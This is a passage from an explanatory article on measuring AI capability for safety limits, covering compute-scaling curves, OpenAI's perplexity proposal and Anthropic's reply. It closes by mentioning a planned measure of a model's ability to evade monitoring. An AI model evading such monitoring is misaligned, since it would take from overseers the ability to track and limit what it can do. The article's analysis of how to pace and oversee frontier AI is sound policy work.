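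The loop could therefore work well in mathematics and programming and badly elsewhere, a possibility Ord also raises. Where it works, more thinking time can lead to a better mind, but only after a developer trains a new model. This is the indirect route Bostrom described.

### One score or a whole curve

Researchers need a measure that shows whether one model is better than another or just thinks for longer. Noam Brown argues that a single benchmark score hides how much a model's performance depends on compute. This matters for safety because a model that seems harmless with little compute may be dangerous with a lot. Brown therefore wants companies' preparedness frameworks, their rules for handling dangerous abilities, to account for realistic uses of large amounts of compute.

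These made-up scores show what a curve adds:

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 million | 50% | 70% |
| 10 million | 50% | 70% |

Model A looks better with a budget of 1,000 or 10,000 tokens, and Model B looks better with 100,000 or more. A researcher could instead compare how many tokens each model needs to reach a given score. A reaches 40% with a tenth as many tokens as B, but only B can ever reach 60%.

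Suppose model A needed a tenth as many tokens as model B to reach any given score. B could then always match A by thinking ten times longer. This can't be the case if their curves of score against tokens cross or level off at different heights. Comparing whole curves is therefore a practical way to test whether a difference in quality is only a difference in speed.

Researchers can also plot a curve for people, with spending in dollars on the horizontal axis, and find the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person with the same budget. This measure is useful where models do better on small budgets but people keep improving for longer as spending rises. If a model beats people at every budget, there is no largest budget to report.

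Scaling curves are hard to measure well. AISI took its results for small budgets from long runs, in which the model had no need to finish quickly. A model told it has only 1,000 tokens may use a quicker method than one told it has 10 million, so separate runs with announced budgets could produce a different curve.

### Perplexity, a measure without thinking time

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that leaves thinking time out entirely. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test text, the tester notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of

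−ln p

so a lower number means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are averages per token, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

Pachocki chose perplexity because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, while other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the resulting proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.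 Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

According to OpenAI, a chain of thought doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Perplexity is therefore one of the purest available measures of what a model can do without extra time, but it misses a lot of progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. Except for GPT-4.5, which was larger, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

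Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December. Kaplan calls pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool, but objects that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's reply, with scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
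|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best, but it scored 12 points below o3 on the index. GPT-4o and o1 had the same perplexity, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Because o1 had reasoning training and also thought for longer, we can't tell how much of that gain came from the longer thinking alone. Three Claude Sonnet models also had nearly equal perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140.

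Kaplan's other objections, as oaoage summarizes them, are about how developers would respond to a limit. Developers could change the number by altering the training setup or the test format. They would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If one model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token and uses 1.3 tokens per word, and another has 0.70 and uses 1.6, the second scores better per token but predicts the text less well, because its total per word is 1.12 against 1.04. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Even with that adjustment, Kaplan's and OpenAI's figures would not be directly comparable, because each company tests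 its models on its own code.

Better predictions don't always mean more correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its perplexity gets worse unless its accuracy rises enough to match. On two-option questions, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 70% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.53. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a worse log-perplexity of 0.70, because its few mistakes count heavily.

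Perplexity can measure how good a model is before it does any thinking, which scores from reasoning models can't isolate. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 therefore came from models that were better even before they started thinking. This is evidence against crediting the breakthroughs to longer thinking alone, though those models may also have had better reinforcement learning. The shape of the pretraining trend is less certain, because OpenAI had little unseen text to test on, and Ord suspects that the measurement may have distorted the trend.

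Which models a limit on AI blocks could depend heavily on the measure it uses. A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a limit of 140 on the capability index would have blocked o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Similarly, if the hypothetical model A also had lower perplexity than model B, a limit based on perplexity or on scores at 1,000 tokens could block A and allow B, even though B can do much more with a large budget. Under a perplexity limit alone, a developer could also leave B's pretraining unchanged and keep raising its maximum performance with reinforcement learning. Anthropic plans to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.
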